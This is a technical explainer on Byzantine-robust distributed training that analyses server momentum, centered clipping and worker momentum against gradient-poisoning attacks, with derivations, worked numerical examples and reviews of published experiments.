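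This does not contradict Theorem II, because the theorem assumes that workers cannot remove their noise. In problem one, a worker that could process a complete dataset would compute the exact gradient μx − G. All honest workers would then send the same vector, and the fake vectors would be easy to identify.

Byz-VR-MARINA requires an occasional pass through all the data. With 50,000 examples and mini-batches of 32, setting p to 32/50,000 means one full pass about every 1,560 rounds, and these passes take no more computation in total than the mini-batches between them. Full passes are impossible when data arrive as an endless stream, and they do not remove all the noise when training randomly alters each example, as image training often does. The paper's main experiment is also an easy case, a logistic regression with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker. Byz-VR-MARINA converged faster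 there than the methods it was compared with, including worker momentum.

### Momentum applied by the server

Server momentum is a good test of the theorem, because it has memory but does not tell workers apart. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, analyse a version in which the workers send raw gradients and keep no running average. That suits phones and sensors that take part only now and then. The server merges the messages into an aggregate a and then computes

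z ← βz + a

x ← x − η(βz + a)

Nesterov's momentum differs from ordinary momentum in the second line, which adds the newest aggregate again. If the aggregation rule is permutation-invariant, so is the whole method.

The main convergence result bounds the average squared gradient by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as 1/(ηK) over K rounds and one proportional to the step size η. With small enough steps and enough rounds, both terms become as small as desired, which seems at first to conflict with Theorem II.

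The result depends on an assumption about the aggregate. At every point xₖ that the run visits, it must satisfy

⟨E[aₖ], ∇f(xₖ)⟩ ≥ (1 − sin γ)‖∇f(xₖ)‖²

for some fixed angle γ below 90 degrees. This is a stricter form of the condition for progress that inner-product manipulation targets, and a time-coupled attack makes it fail near the minimum. In the one-parameter bowl with a steady bias b, the average aggregate μx + b and the true gradient μx have opposite signs between x = −b/μ and x = 0.

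Server momentum does not change this. If the aggregate stays constant, it multiplies the aggregate's effect on the model by 1/(1 − β), which is 20 at β = 0.95. But it multiplies the attacker's push and the opposing gradient by the same factor, so the two still balance at x = −b/μ for every β.

The November 2026 revision of the paper addresses this gap in its supplementary material. Xu and colleagues show that, for an (f, κ)-robust rule and workers with the same data, the assumption is guaranteed only where the true gradient is longer than √κ·σ. They then derive a bound that holds everywhere:

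average of E‖∇f(xₖ)‖² ≤ 4(1 − β)Δ/(ηK) + Cη + 2κσ²

Δ is the excess loss at the start, and C collects constants that depend on β, κ, σ², the smoothness L and the number of honest workers. The first term vanishes as the number of rounds grows, and the second as the step size shrinks. The third contains neither the step size nor β, so no choice of either reduces it, and it is the same without momentum (β = 0). Xu and colleagues connect this remainder with the non-vanishing error of memoryless aggregation that Karimireddy and colleagues found.

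An upper bound like this cannot show that the remaining error is real, since a better proof might remove it. Theorem II rules this out by giving a lower bound for the same method. For δ = 0.2, Theorem II's two problems imply a squared gradient of at least 0.004σ², and the 25-worker example raises this to 0.04σ². The upper bound is much larger, at 0.67σ² for a rule with the smallest possible κ, 5.3σ² for the trimmed mean and 16σ² for Krum. The worst-case remaining error for a given rule is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 17.

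Xu and colleagues also tested their server momentum on MNIST against attacks designed to get past robust rules. Krum collapsed under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Under inner-product manipulation, its accuracy stayed at random guessing for about 700 steps and then reached only about 85%. The trimmed mean and Bulyan collapsed under both attacks. Xu and colleagues conclude that server momentum does not prevent failures caused by the aggregation rule.

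Centered clipping was the only rule in this test to reach high accuracy under all the attacks, even though Theorem II applied because the workers sent raw gradients. The theorem guarantees only that the method has an error floor on at least one problem, and a low floor doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on handwritten digits. The 2κσ² bound does not explain the result, because centered clipping with a fixed radius has no finite κ. Karimireddy and colleagues had also found that centered clipping could reach good accuracy on CIFAR-10 without momentum.

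## Centered clipping, step by step

Theorem II still applies to centered clipping alone. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the method to fix a different problem with the median, Krum and similar rules, which can return the wrong answer even when every worker is honest.

### Wrong answers from honest workers

Noise with a single peak can cause the same problem as the two-peaked noise in the ±1 example if it is skewed. Karimireddy and colleagues use the example of values x ≥ 1 with probability density 3/x⁴. Most of these values lie just above 1, but occasional large ones pull the mean up to 1.5, while the median is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Adding workers doesn't help, because the median of a larger sample converges to 1.26 rather than to the mean.

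The gap of 0.24 acts like a steady push from an attacker. In the one-parameter bowl with μ = 0.1, noise of this shape makes the median settle 2.4 away from the minimum, almost as far as five Byzantine workers out of 25 moved it in the earlier example. A trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the values at each end does little better, settling on 1.30.

Theorem I of the same paper shows more generally that, on some simple convex problems with bounded-variance noise, plain averaging converges to the minimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not. This holds for any number of workers, even with no attackers.

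Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this effect on MNIST. They resampled the digits so that each class was half as common as the one before, which put half the images in the first class and a quarter in the second. They then shuffled the data, divided it equally among 16 honest workers and used mini-batches of one image. Each gradient therefore came from a single class, and gradients from the same class were much more alike than gradients from different classes. As a result, a rule that selects a middle value kept returning a gradient from one of the two common classes. The two medians and Krum got stuck near 75% accuracy, the combined share of those classes, and the model did not learn to recognize the other eight digits.

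Centered clipping and the trimmed mean had no such ceiling. The trimmed mean's success may not be informative, though, because the paper defines it as dropping δn values at each end. With no Byzantine workers, it drops none and is just the plain average.

Mini-batches of one image are an extreme case. In larger batches, averaging over many examples makes the noise nearly normal, and a normal distribution has the same mean and median. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches. They advise caution with imbalanced data and language tasks, where gradient noise often has long tails.

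### The rule

Centered clipping takes the n messages, a centre v, a radius τ and a number of iterations. In each iteration the server computes

cᵢ = (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

v ← v + (1/n) Σ cᵢ

The vector mᵢ − v is the offset of message i from the centre. The server shortens any offset longer than τ to length τ, keeping its direction, and leaves the others unchanged. It then averages all n offsets and adds the result to v. It does not reject any messages or try to identify Byzantine workers.

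One message can therefore move the result by at most τ/n per iteration (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*). All δn Byzantine workers together can move it by at most δτ, however large their messages are.

By default, the server runs one iteration and uses the previous round's aggregate as the centre. That aggregate is a reasonable starting point because the model moves only a little in each round, so the true gradient changes little too. Choosing τ is harder because a good value depends on how far apart the honest messages are.

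### Five messages, one of them false

Suppose four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and a Byzantine worker sends 100. The honest mean is 1.0, but the plain average of all five messages is 20.8. Let the centre be v = 0.8 and the radius τ = 0.5.

The honest offsets are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, all within the radius. The false message has an offset of 99.2, which the server cuts to 0.5, and any message of 1.3 or more would also contribute 0.5. The five offsets add up to 1.3, so their average is 0.26 and the new centre is 1.06.

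A second iteration starts from 1.06 and gives 1.112, and a third gives 1.1224. The sequence tends to 1.125, the point where the four honest messages pull down exactly as hard as the false one pulls up:

4 · (1.0 − v) + 0.5 = 0

More iterations make the answer worse here because the old centre happened to lie on the opposite side of the honest mean from the attacker. They help when the starting centre is far from the honest values. For example, starting from v = −50, the server clips all five messages and moves by exactly 0.5 per iteration, so it needs about a hundred iterations to get near the honest values.

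Halving the radius to 0.25 halves the final error, to 0.0625. The median of the five messages is exactly 1.0, which is more accurate than the centered clipping result, but only because these honest values are symmetric.

If the attacker sends 1.2 instead of 100, the message's offset from 0.8 is 0.4, which is inside the radius. The server therefore clips nothing, and the result is 1.04, the plain average of the five messages. A false message within τ of the centre has its full effect, so if the attacker repeats this push in every round, the errors add up just as they do under averaging.

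### Between the mean and the median

Clipping is closely related to the Huber loss, which statisticians have used since 1964 to estimate averages from contaminated data. For a message at distance r from a candidate answer v, the loss is

φ(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ τ, and φ(r) = τr − τ²/2 if r > τ

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the messages, and the geometric median minimizes the sum of plain distances. The Huber loss grows with the squared distance for messages near v and with the plain distance for those farther away. Its gradient with respect to v is the negative of the clipped offset, so each iteration of centered clipping is one step of gradient descent on the average Huber loss, with step size 1.

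If the server keeps iterating with a fixed radius τ, it approaches the point where the clipped offsets cancel, as at 1.125 in the example. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) notes that this point becomes the mean for very large τ and the geometric median as τ approaches zero. On the skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26, clipping settles at 1.41 for τ = 1 and at 1.48 for τ = 3.9, both above the median because the rare large values still pull the result upward.

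*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) proposes minimizing the Huber loss directly, again because the mean is accurate but fragile and the geometric median is robust but inaccurate even without an attack. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that Huber loss minimization and centered clipping are equivalent in the limit of many iterations, but the default version of centered clipping stops after one.

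### Why the error is of order δρ²

Karimireddy and colleagues prove in Theorem IV that centered clipping meets their definition of a robust aggregator. In the simplest case, no honest message is longer than ρ, and the server clips every message to length ρ around zero. This leaves the honest messages unchanged, and the Byzantine workers can shift the average only by an amount of order δρ. The squared error is therefore of order δ²ρ², which is smaller than the δρ² that the definition allows.

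Honest messages have no such strict limit, because the definition bounds only their average squared distance from each other. A few may lie very far from the others, and clipping shortens those as well. The proof must account for both the resulting error and the attacker's influence, and for the tradeoff between them.

Let h be the expected value of an honest message, and suppose that the centre v has an expected squared distance of at most B² from h. Suppose also that v is independent of the honest messages. After one iteration, the new centre v′ satisfies

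E‖v′ − h‖² ≤ 2(1 − δ)² · (clipping bias + honest variance) + 2δ² · attacker influence

- The clipping bias is the squared average shift that clipping causes in the honest messages. An honest message at distance d > τ from v loses less than d, and d is less than d²/τ. The average loss is therefore at most E[d²]/τ. Since E[d²] is of order ρ² + B², the bias is of order (ρ² + B²)²/τ².
- The honest variance is the noise left in the average of the clipped honest messages. Clipping cannot increase the variance of a message, and averaging at least n/2 independent messages brings it down to 2ρ²/n or less. One Byzantine worker is enough to make δ at least 1/n, so this term is at most 2δρ².
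- The attacker influence is the average squared distance between the clipped false messages and h. They lie within τ of v, so this distance is of order τ² + B².

A larger radius reduces the clipping bias and strengthens the attacker, while the bound on the honest variance stays the same. If B is no larger than ρ, the parts that depend on the radius are, apart from constants,

ρ⁴/τ² + δ²τ²

The sum is smallest at τ = ρ/√δ, where both parts equal δρ². With ρ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this radius is 3.16 and the sum is 0.2. Halving or doubling the radius raises the sum to about 0.43.

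The rare large values in the proof of the one-round limit also had size ρ/√δ. Honest workers can send values that large often enough to affect the mean, so a much smaller radius would remove real information about it. A much larger radius would let the attacker send values that honest workers send too rarely to matter.

With the constants put back, the result for one iteration is

E‖v′ − h‖² ≤ 8δB² + 22δρ²

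If the old centre was within about ρ of the right answer, the new error is at most 30δρ². The radius that the paper prints for this step is

τ² = 4(1 − δ)(4ρ² + 4B²/3)/(√3 · δ)

For ρ = B = 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives τ = 10.5. The constants 8 and 22 correspond to a radius about 1.6 times smaller, 6.4 here. This mistake slightly changes the constants but not the order of the error.

### Where the constant 4,000 comes from

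A server without a good centre has to iterate, and this breaks the independence that the proof relies on. After the first iteration, v depends on the honest messages themselves. The clipped messages then depend on each other through v, so the proof can no longer assume that averaging reduces their noise. The bound on the honest variance rises from 2δρ² to ρ², and each iteration changes the error bound by

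B² ← 6.45δB² + 5ρ²

This works for δ up to 0.15. The error from a bad starting point shrinks with every iteration, but the bound never falls below 5ρ², even when δ is tiny. At δ = 0.15, the bound levels off at 154ρ².

Karimireddy and colleagues get around this by splitting the messages at random. The server iterates on two thirds of them to find a decent centre, and then runs one last iteration on the remaining third, which is independent of that centre. In the worst case all the Byzantine workers land in the same group, so their share may rise to 1.5δ in the larger group and 3δ in the smaller one. The limit of 0.15 for the larger group therefore means that δ can be at most 0.1 overall. After k iterations from a centre with initial error B₀², the bound is

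E‖v − x̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)ᵏB₀² + 4000δρ²

Here x̄ is the honest average. The first term vanishes as k grows, which leaves a robust aggregator with δmax = 0.1 and c = 4000. At δ = 0.1, the first term shrinks by only 3% per iteration, so halving it takes about 23 iterations.

Theorem IV, as stated in the body of the paper, gives a stronger guarantee, with δ up to 0.15 and a constant of 1,360, and does not mention a split. The proof in the appendix supports only the weaker figures. Karimireddy and colleagues call the split a technicality and expect similar guarantees for the plain rule, which is the one people use in practice. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* states that the plain rule has a similar guarantee if the fourth power of the distance between honest messages also has a bounded average. This condition excludes the skewed distribution that defeats the median, because that distribution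 has an infinite fourth moment.

In ordinary training, the centre comes from the previous round. If workers send raw gradients, the noise in the new gradients is independent of that centre, and the one-iteration bound applies without a split as long as the centre is good enough. Worker momentum removes this independence because each new message still contains most of the old one.

The constant 4,000 is too large for the bound to be directly useful. The bound falls below ρ² only if fewer than one worker in 4,000 is Byzantine, so it gives no useful guarantee for a group of 25. Most of the constant comes from the factor 154, which describes the worst case at δ = 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the same steps give a constant of about 500. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) adapts the proof to fixed vectors, without probabilities, and gets a bound of 8,000δ times the honest variance, which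 is the same size because ρ² is twice that variance.

### Later bounds with smaller constants

Newer analyses use (f, κ)-robustness, which involves no probabilities, so they don't need independence or a split. The 2021 bound corresponds to κ = 8000δ in these terms, which is 800 when δ = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues prove that centered clipping achieves

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

for any δ below one half. This settles a question that the 2021 paper had left open, how large a Byzantine share the rule can withstand. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, obtain κ = 2f/(n − 3f) for a Huber variant with an adaptive threshold, provided that fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. The table compares the guaranteed values of κ, where smaller is better.

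| Rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible value | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Huber variant (Gaucher and colleagues) | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Centered clipping with the ideal radius (Wang and colleagues) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The value for centered clipping depends on a radius that the server cannot compute. In every iteration, Wang and colleagues set

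τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (‖v − x̄‖² + honest variance)

and both quantities in the second bracket require knowing which workers are honest. A fixed radius has no finite κ because a Byzantine minority can shift the result even when the honest messages are identical and their variance is zero.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) studies a setting without a server, and its clipping radius also requires exact knowledge of the honest group. Let b be the total weight of the Byzantine messages and S the weighted sum of the honest messages' squared distances from the centre. Clipping the honest messages at radius τ introduces an error of at most S/τ, and the attackers add at most bτ. At the best radius, √(S/b), the squared error is at most 4bS. The proof is much shorter than the 2021 one and gives a far smaller constant, but the paper does not establish how much of the guarantee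 holds with an estimated radius.

Wang and colleagues also criticize clipping for giving obvious outliers a permanent influence. In their example, ten honest messages scatter around (0, 0) and nine false ones lie near (10, 10). Even if the centre starts at the mean of the honest messages, repeated clipping moves it towards the false ones. Their alternative ignores every message beyond the radius, and in this example it finds the honest mean.

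The criticism is fair for this example but weaker as a claim about the worst case. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the squared error is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest variance when all the false messages lie far out in the same direction and no honest message is clipped. No rule can guarantee a smaller error. An attacker who knows the radius can also place false messages just inside it, where the alternative rule counts them in full. Ignoring distant messages can also reduce accuracy by excluding honest ones. On the skewed distribution with mean 1.5, a rule that discards everything beyond τ = 3.9 settles at 1.46, compared with 1.48 for clipping.

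### Computing cost and secure aggregation

Centered clipping measures the distance from each worker's message to the centre, while Krum measures the distance between every pair of messages. For 25 workers, that means 25 distances instead of 300, and for 1,000 workers, 1,000 instead of 499,500. Each distance involves every parameter of the model, so the difference matters for large groups. Each further iteration of clipping repeats the whole pass, but the computation still grows only in proportion to the number of workers. Karimireddy and colleagues tried one, three and five iterations on CIFAR-10 and made one the default because the final accuracy was stable.

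Another advantage of a single iteration is that, once the server has announced v and τ, each message can be clipped independently and the server needs only the sum of the results. Otsuka and colleagues use this property to process gradients as they arrive from fast and slow workers. They also prove that, without the announced centre or similar side information, a plain average of separately transformed messages cannot be a robust aggregator. If all honest workers send the same vector, a robust aggregator must output that vector whatever the others send. A fixed transformation can ensure this only by mapping all false messages to the same value, which makes it ignore the honest ones as well.

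Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that centered clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server learn the sum of the workers' messages without seeing any single one. The workers can clip their own messages before the protocol adds them up. Krum is hard to combine with such protocols because it compares individual messages.

However, a Byzantine worker has no reason to clip, and the server cannot tell whether it did. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) requires each worker to supply a cryptographic proof that its update lies in the permitted range. To make the proof efficient, the protocol replaces the radius with a box, which limits each entry separately. Workers submit the entries bit by bit and prove that every bit is 0 or 1. With d parameters and a limit of s per entry, a Byzantine worker's message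 can still have length s√d, whereas a radius of s would limit it to s.

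## Worker momentum, step by step

Centered clipping alone does not stop an attacker who repeats a small false message in every round. Worker momentum reduces the noise in the honest messages, so a false message must be smaller to avoid standing out.

### The algorithm

Algorithm 2 of Karimireddy and colleagues takes a starting model x, a step size η, a momentum parameter β and any robust aggregation rule AGG. Every worker starts with mᵢ = 0, and each round then runs as follows:

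1. The server sends the current model x to all workers.
2. Each honest worker i computes a mini-batch gradient gᵢ(x).
3. It updates its running average: mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ(x) + βmᵢ.
4. It sends mᵢ to the server. Byzantine workers may send anything.
5. The server computes m̂ = AGG(m₁, …, mₙ) and updates the model: x ← x − ηm̂.

Only the third step is new. Each worker stores one more vector the size of the model, but the messages do not get longer.

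The server keeps no record of individual workers. Each honest worker averages its own past gradients, but a Byzantine worker does not have to, and its messages can be unrelated from one round to the next. Momentum therefore works by drawing the honest messages closer together, not by building up evidence against an attacker. The result still depends on which worker computed which gradient, so Theorem II does not apply.

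The convergence proof differs from the algorithm only in giving the first gradient full weight, so the first message is a complete gradient. If momentum started from zero with β = 0.99, the messages would need 69 rounds to reach half the length of a constant gradient.

### How averaging shrinks honest noise

Written out, an honest worker's message is a weighted sum of all its gradients so far, with α = 1 − β:

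mᵢ = α(gₜ + βgₜ₋₁ + β²gₜ₋₂ + …)

The noise in each round is independent of the noise in earlier rounds, so the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. In a long run, the variance of the message approaches

α²σ²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = α²σ²/(1 − β²) = σ² · α/(2 − α)

The last step uses 1 − β² = (1 − β)(1 + β) = α(2 − α). At β = 0.9, the variance falls to 0.1/1.9, or 5.3% of σ², and the standard deviation falls to 23% of σ. At β = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 7% of σ. A plain average would need 19 independent gradients to match the noise level at β = 0.9 and 199 to match it at β = 0.99. A worker with mini-batches of 32 examples therefore gets the noise level of a batch of 608 at β = 0.9, or 6,368 at β = 0.99, without computing extra gradients.

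The spread between two honest workers, ρ², shrinks by the same factor, because workers with the same data differ only in their noise. For round t, Karimireddy and colleagues prove the bound

ρ² ≤ 2σ²(α + (1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹)

For small α, the first term is about twice the exact value, because the proof replaces (1 − α)² with the larger 1 − α. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) keeps the exact factor α/(2 − α). The second term comes from the first gradient, which entered with full weight. In the exact calculation, this contribution takes about 14 rounds to fall to the level of the lasting noise at β = 0.9, and about 260 rounds at β = 0.99. The attacker can do more harm during those rounds.

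Momentum does not reduce the total noise over a training run. Each gradient enters many successive messages with weights that add up to 1, so over a long run the messages add up to almost the same total as the raw gradients. On the flat stretch in the earlier example, the model would therefore drift about as far with plain averaging of momenta as with plain averaging of raw gradients. Momentum helps only when combined with an aggregation rule whose error shrinks as the honest messages get closer together.

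### What remains of a steady push

Suppose that a Byzantine worker follows the algorithm but adds the same vector p to its gradient in every round. Its running average then contains

αp(1 + β + β² + …) = p

The weights add up to 1, so the push keeps its full size while the honest noise around it shrinks. With five Byzantine workers out of 25 and σ = 1, a false value 0.25 above the honest mean lay in the middle of the raw gradients and became the median. Among the honest momenta, the same value lies 1.1 standard deviations above the honest mean at β = 0.9 and 3.5 at β = 0.99. At β = 0.9, about 17 of the 20 honest values lie below it, so the median is almost always an honest value.

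An attacker who knows about the momentum will use a smaller push. The formula for z in the *A Little Is Enough* attack depends only on the numbers of workers, so z stays at 0.25. But the attacker must multiply z by the standard deviation of the momenta, which shrinks the push to 0.057 at β = 0.9 and 0.018 at β = 0.99. In the one-parameter bowl with μ = 0.1, the median's resting point moves from −2.5 to −0.57 at β = 0.9, or to −0.18 at β = 0.99.

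The attacker gains little by sending larger values. If all five false values are above every honest one, the median is the 13th-lowest honest momentum, which is on average 0.31 standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.9 this is a bias of 0.07, the largest that any choice of false values can produce.

Karimireddy and colleagues write that time-coupled perturbations become easy to detect because averaging does not reduce them. This holds for an attacker who ignores the momentum. If the attacker adapts to it, a push small enough to blend in still does less damage than it would without momentum. Some newer tests assume an attacker who adapts. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) runs a version of the *A Little Is Enough* attack in which the Byzantine workers scale the standard deviations of the honest momenta by the multiplier that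 moves the aggregate as far as possible from the honest mean.

Some bias remains at any fixed β below 1, so the error floor vanishes only if β is set closer to 1 for longer planned runs.

With worker momentum, the median also settles at or near the minimum in both of the problems that no permutation-invariant method could distinguish. In the version with μ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the median of raw gradients settled at 0, while the minimum of the all-honest problem was at 0.18. With β = 0.99, each message in that problem mixes common and rare gradients, so it lies near x − 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the median settles within about 0.01 of the minimum. In the attacked problem, the honest workers have no noise, so a majority of the messages are still identical and the median remains exact.

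### The average lags behind the model

An honest worker's average includes older gradients, which it computed when the model had different parameters. The average age of these gradients is β/α rounds, which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as accepting higher bias in return for lower variance.

The size of the bias follows from smoothness. If recent aggregates have length at most M, the model moves by at most ηM per round and the true gradient changes by at most LηM. Weighting each past gradient by its share in the average gives

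lag error ≤ LηM · β/α

Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound eleven times larger unless the step size falls. The convergence proof sets α = 8Lη, which keeps the lag error below M/8. Under that rule, each value of β comes with its own step size:

| β | Honest noise left (standard deviation) | Average age of gradients | Step size η | Median's resting point under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 rounds | 0.125/L | −2.5 |
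| 0.9 | 23% | 9 rounds | 0.0125/L | −0.57 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 99 rounds | 0.00125/L | −0.18 |

The last column is for the bowl with μ = 0.1 under the adapted *A Little Is Enough* attack. The resting point does not depend on the step size.

The model overshoots if the step is too large. In the same bowl without noise or attackers, with η = 0.1 and a starting point of 1, the model approaches 0 from one side at β = 0.9. At β = 0.99, it passes the minimum and reaches about −0.16 after roughly 360 rounds, because the average still contains gradients from further up the slope. Cutting η to 0.01 removes the overshoot, but the model then moves towards the minimum about ten times more slowly.

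All honest workers computed their old gradients at the same sequence of models, so with the same data their averages lag in the same way and stay close together. The lag therefore does not help the attacker, but it does harm the optimization, because the server gets a precise estimate of a slightly outdated gradient.

Outdated averages do not always reduce accuracy in practice. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) proposes DeMoA, which reuses momentum from earlier rounds when only some workers take part. In a test with 20 honest workers and plain averaging, DeMoA consistently outperformed FedCM, another federated method.

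### Averaging before or after aggregation

With a median, the remaining bias depends on whether averaging over time comes before or after the median. Suppose the five Byzantine workers again send values 0.25 standard deviations above the honest mean. If the server takes the median in each round and then averages the medians over time, the bias stays at about 0.25 for every β. If the workers average first, the same attack at β = 0.9 can push values only 0.057 above the honest mean, which is roughly the bias of the median.

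Momentum at the server still helped in some experiments. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) compared four rules, including centered clipping, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Server momentum improved accuracy in most cases. The geometric median gained more than 25% on Fashion-MNIST under the mimic attack, in which the Byzantine workers copy an honest one.

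The paper attributes the gain to a shared anchor, a multiple of the previous aggregate that pulls all workers' updates in a common direction. This explanation is incomplete for rules such as the median and the geometric median, because adding the same vector to every message shifts the rule's output by that vector and leaves the distances between messages unchanged. If the newest updates also get a smaller weight, the differences between them shrink, but so does the information they contribute.

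Smoothing over time is a more convincing reason. The paper also tested training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individual users' data. In those tests, switching off server momentum reduced centered clipping's performance by more than 30% in the worst cases, such as the mimic attack on MNIST. Server momentum averages the aggregates, which removes much of the added noise.

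### The variance-to-norm argument

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault independently developed worker momentum as a defence before Karimireddy and colleagues suggested it. They posted a first version of their paper, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), in February 2020. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit them with the first paper on the subject.

El Mhamdi and colleagues start from a weakness of existing defences, which require the gradient noise to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. They call the ratio of noise to gradient length the variance-norm ratio. Inner-product manipulation exploits this weakness near a minimum, where the true gradient is short.

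Their method increases the variance and still lowers the ratio. That sounds contradictory until one looks at the usual form of momentum, which adds gradients up without the factor α:

mᵢ ← gᵢ(x) + βmᵢ

At β = 0.9, momentum multiplies the variance of the noise by 1/(1 − β²), or 5.3, so it multiplies the standard deviation by 2.3. It multiplies a constant gradient by 1/(1 − β), or 10. The noise therefore falls to 23% of its original size relative to the gradient. The averaged form gives the same result because the two forms differ only in scale.

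The argument holds only if the true gradient keeps roughly the same direction. If it reversed in every round, an extreme case of the problem of outdated gradients, its contributions would largely cancel and the sum would be only 0.53 times as long as one gradient. The noise would still grow 2.3-fold, so the ratio of noise to gradient would be more than four times as high as without momentum.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested worker momentum in 736 configurations with two attacks and six defences, running each configuration five times (3,680 runs in total). Farhadkhani and colleagues identify the attacks as *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation. When an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum always raised it, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%.

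This evidence is much broader than that in most papers in the field, but the measure is lenient. It records the highest accuracy reached during a run, so a model that trains well at first and then loses accuracy under a time-coupled attack can still score well. Also, in up to 40% of the cases with serious damage, the recovery was smaller than 20%.

The first version of this earlier work included a proof that worker momentum lowers the variance-norm ratio, although Karimireddy and colleagues describe the work as an empirical observation without theoretical guarantees. They added a convergence guarantee for the whole training run.

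### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Each worker used mini-batches of 32 images, small enough to leave plenty of gradient noise for the attacker to exploit. They trained for 100 passes through the data, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 75 passes. They compared β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 for five rules: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centered clipping.

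The experiments used four attacks: *A Little Is Enough*, inner-product manipulation with ε = 0.1, and two simpler ones, bit-flipping and label-flipping. Bit-flipping corrupts the gradients directly, while label-flipping corrupts them through false labels on the training images. The baseline was plain averaging without attackers.

Without momentum, all the robust rules, including centered clipping, lost significant accuracy under *A Little Is Enough*. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate for every rule, especially under the two time-coupled attacks. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost all the tests and came very close to the reference under those two attacks.

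Karimireddy and colleagues present these results as training curves from two random seeds, so small differences between the rules mean little. It is also unclear how well centered clipping works without momentum. In a later experiment on its settings, they report that it can achieve good accuracy even at β = 0. They do not define "good", and the loss under *A Little Is Enough* shows that good accuracy is not guaranteed against a time-coupled attack.

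The number of attackers is uncertain too. The main text gives 11 Byzantine workers for inner-product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks, but the appendix gives 11 for the whole comparison. Two details support the appendix. Its z of about 1.06 for *A Little Is Enough* fits 11 attackers among 25 workers, whereas 5 attackers would give 0.25. The reference run also has 14 workers, the number left after removing 11 from 25. If the appendix is right, the rules withstood a far larger Byzantine share under the other attacks than the main text indicates.

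Step size is another complication. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the usual form of momentum, without the factor α, amounts to multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − β). They list the same learning rate for every β. If the runs used the usual form, raising β from 0 to 0.99 also made the effective step size a hundred times larger, while the convergence proof calls for a smaller one. Some of the improvement could then come from faster training instead of better protection. Tuning the learning rate separately for each β would make the comparison more informative.

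### Newer measurements

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) compares seven values of β from 0 to 0.99, each at six learning rates with three seeds per rate. The task was MNIST with different data at each worker, the aggregation rule was the geometric median, and the attack was bit-flipping. In the method, Byz-NSGDM, workers send momenta and the server rescales the aggregate to a fixed length. Values of β between 0.9 and 0.99 consistently beat all lower ones, and the best learning rate changed with β. These results support worker momentum with more careful tuning than in 2021, although bit-flipping is a cruder attack than a small steady shift.

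Malinovsky and colleagues found a much less regular pattern in November 2026. They trained ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 20 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, whose data differed strongly. The server combined the momenta with a version of the geometric median and updated the model with Muon, an optimizer that gives all directions within a weight matrix's update about equal strength. Under an adaptive attack that pushes in a chosen direction, accuracy varied with α:

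| α | β | Honest noise left (standard deviation) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 73.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 42% | 82.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 23% | 74.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 12% | 51.0% |

Moderate averaging gained more than nine percentage points over none. The common choice of β = 0.9 gained less than one, and the setting with the least noise did worst by a wide margin. The lag is a likely reason. At α = 0.03, the gradients in the average have a mean age of 32 rounds, a long time in a run of 500 rounds. Muon's steps also keep a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the model does not slow down near a minimum, which would let the average catch up. Differences between the workers' data contribute as well, because averaging over time does not remove them.

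Heavy momentum can also reduce accuracy without giving much protection. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) examined a backdoor attack and found that raising the honest workers' momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 lowered the backdoor's highest success rate by only about 4 percentage points, while accuracy on the normal task fell by up to 18 points. A backdoor attacker does not need to stop the model from learning its normal task, so the result does not directly apply to attacks that try to halt training.

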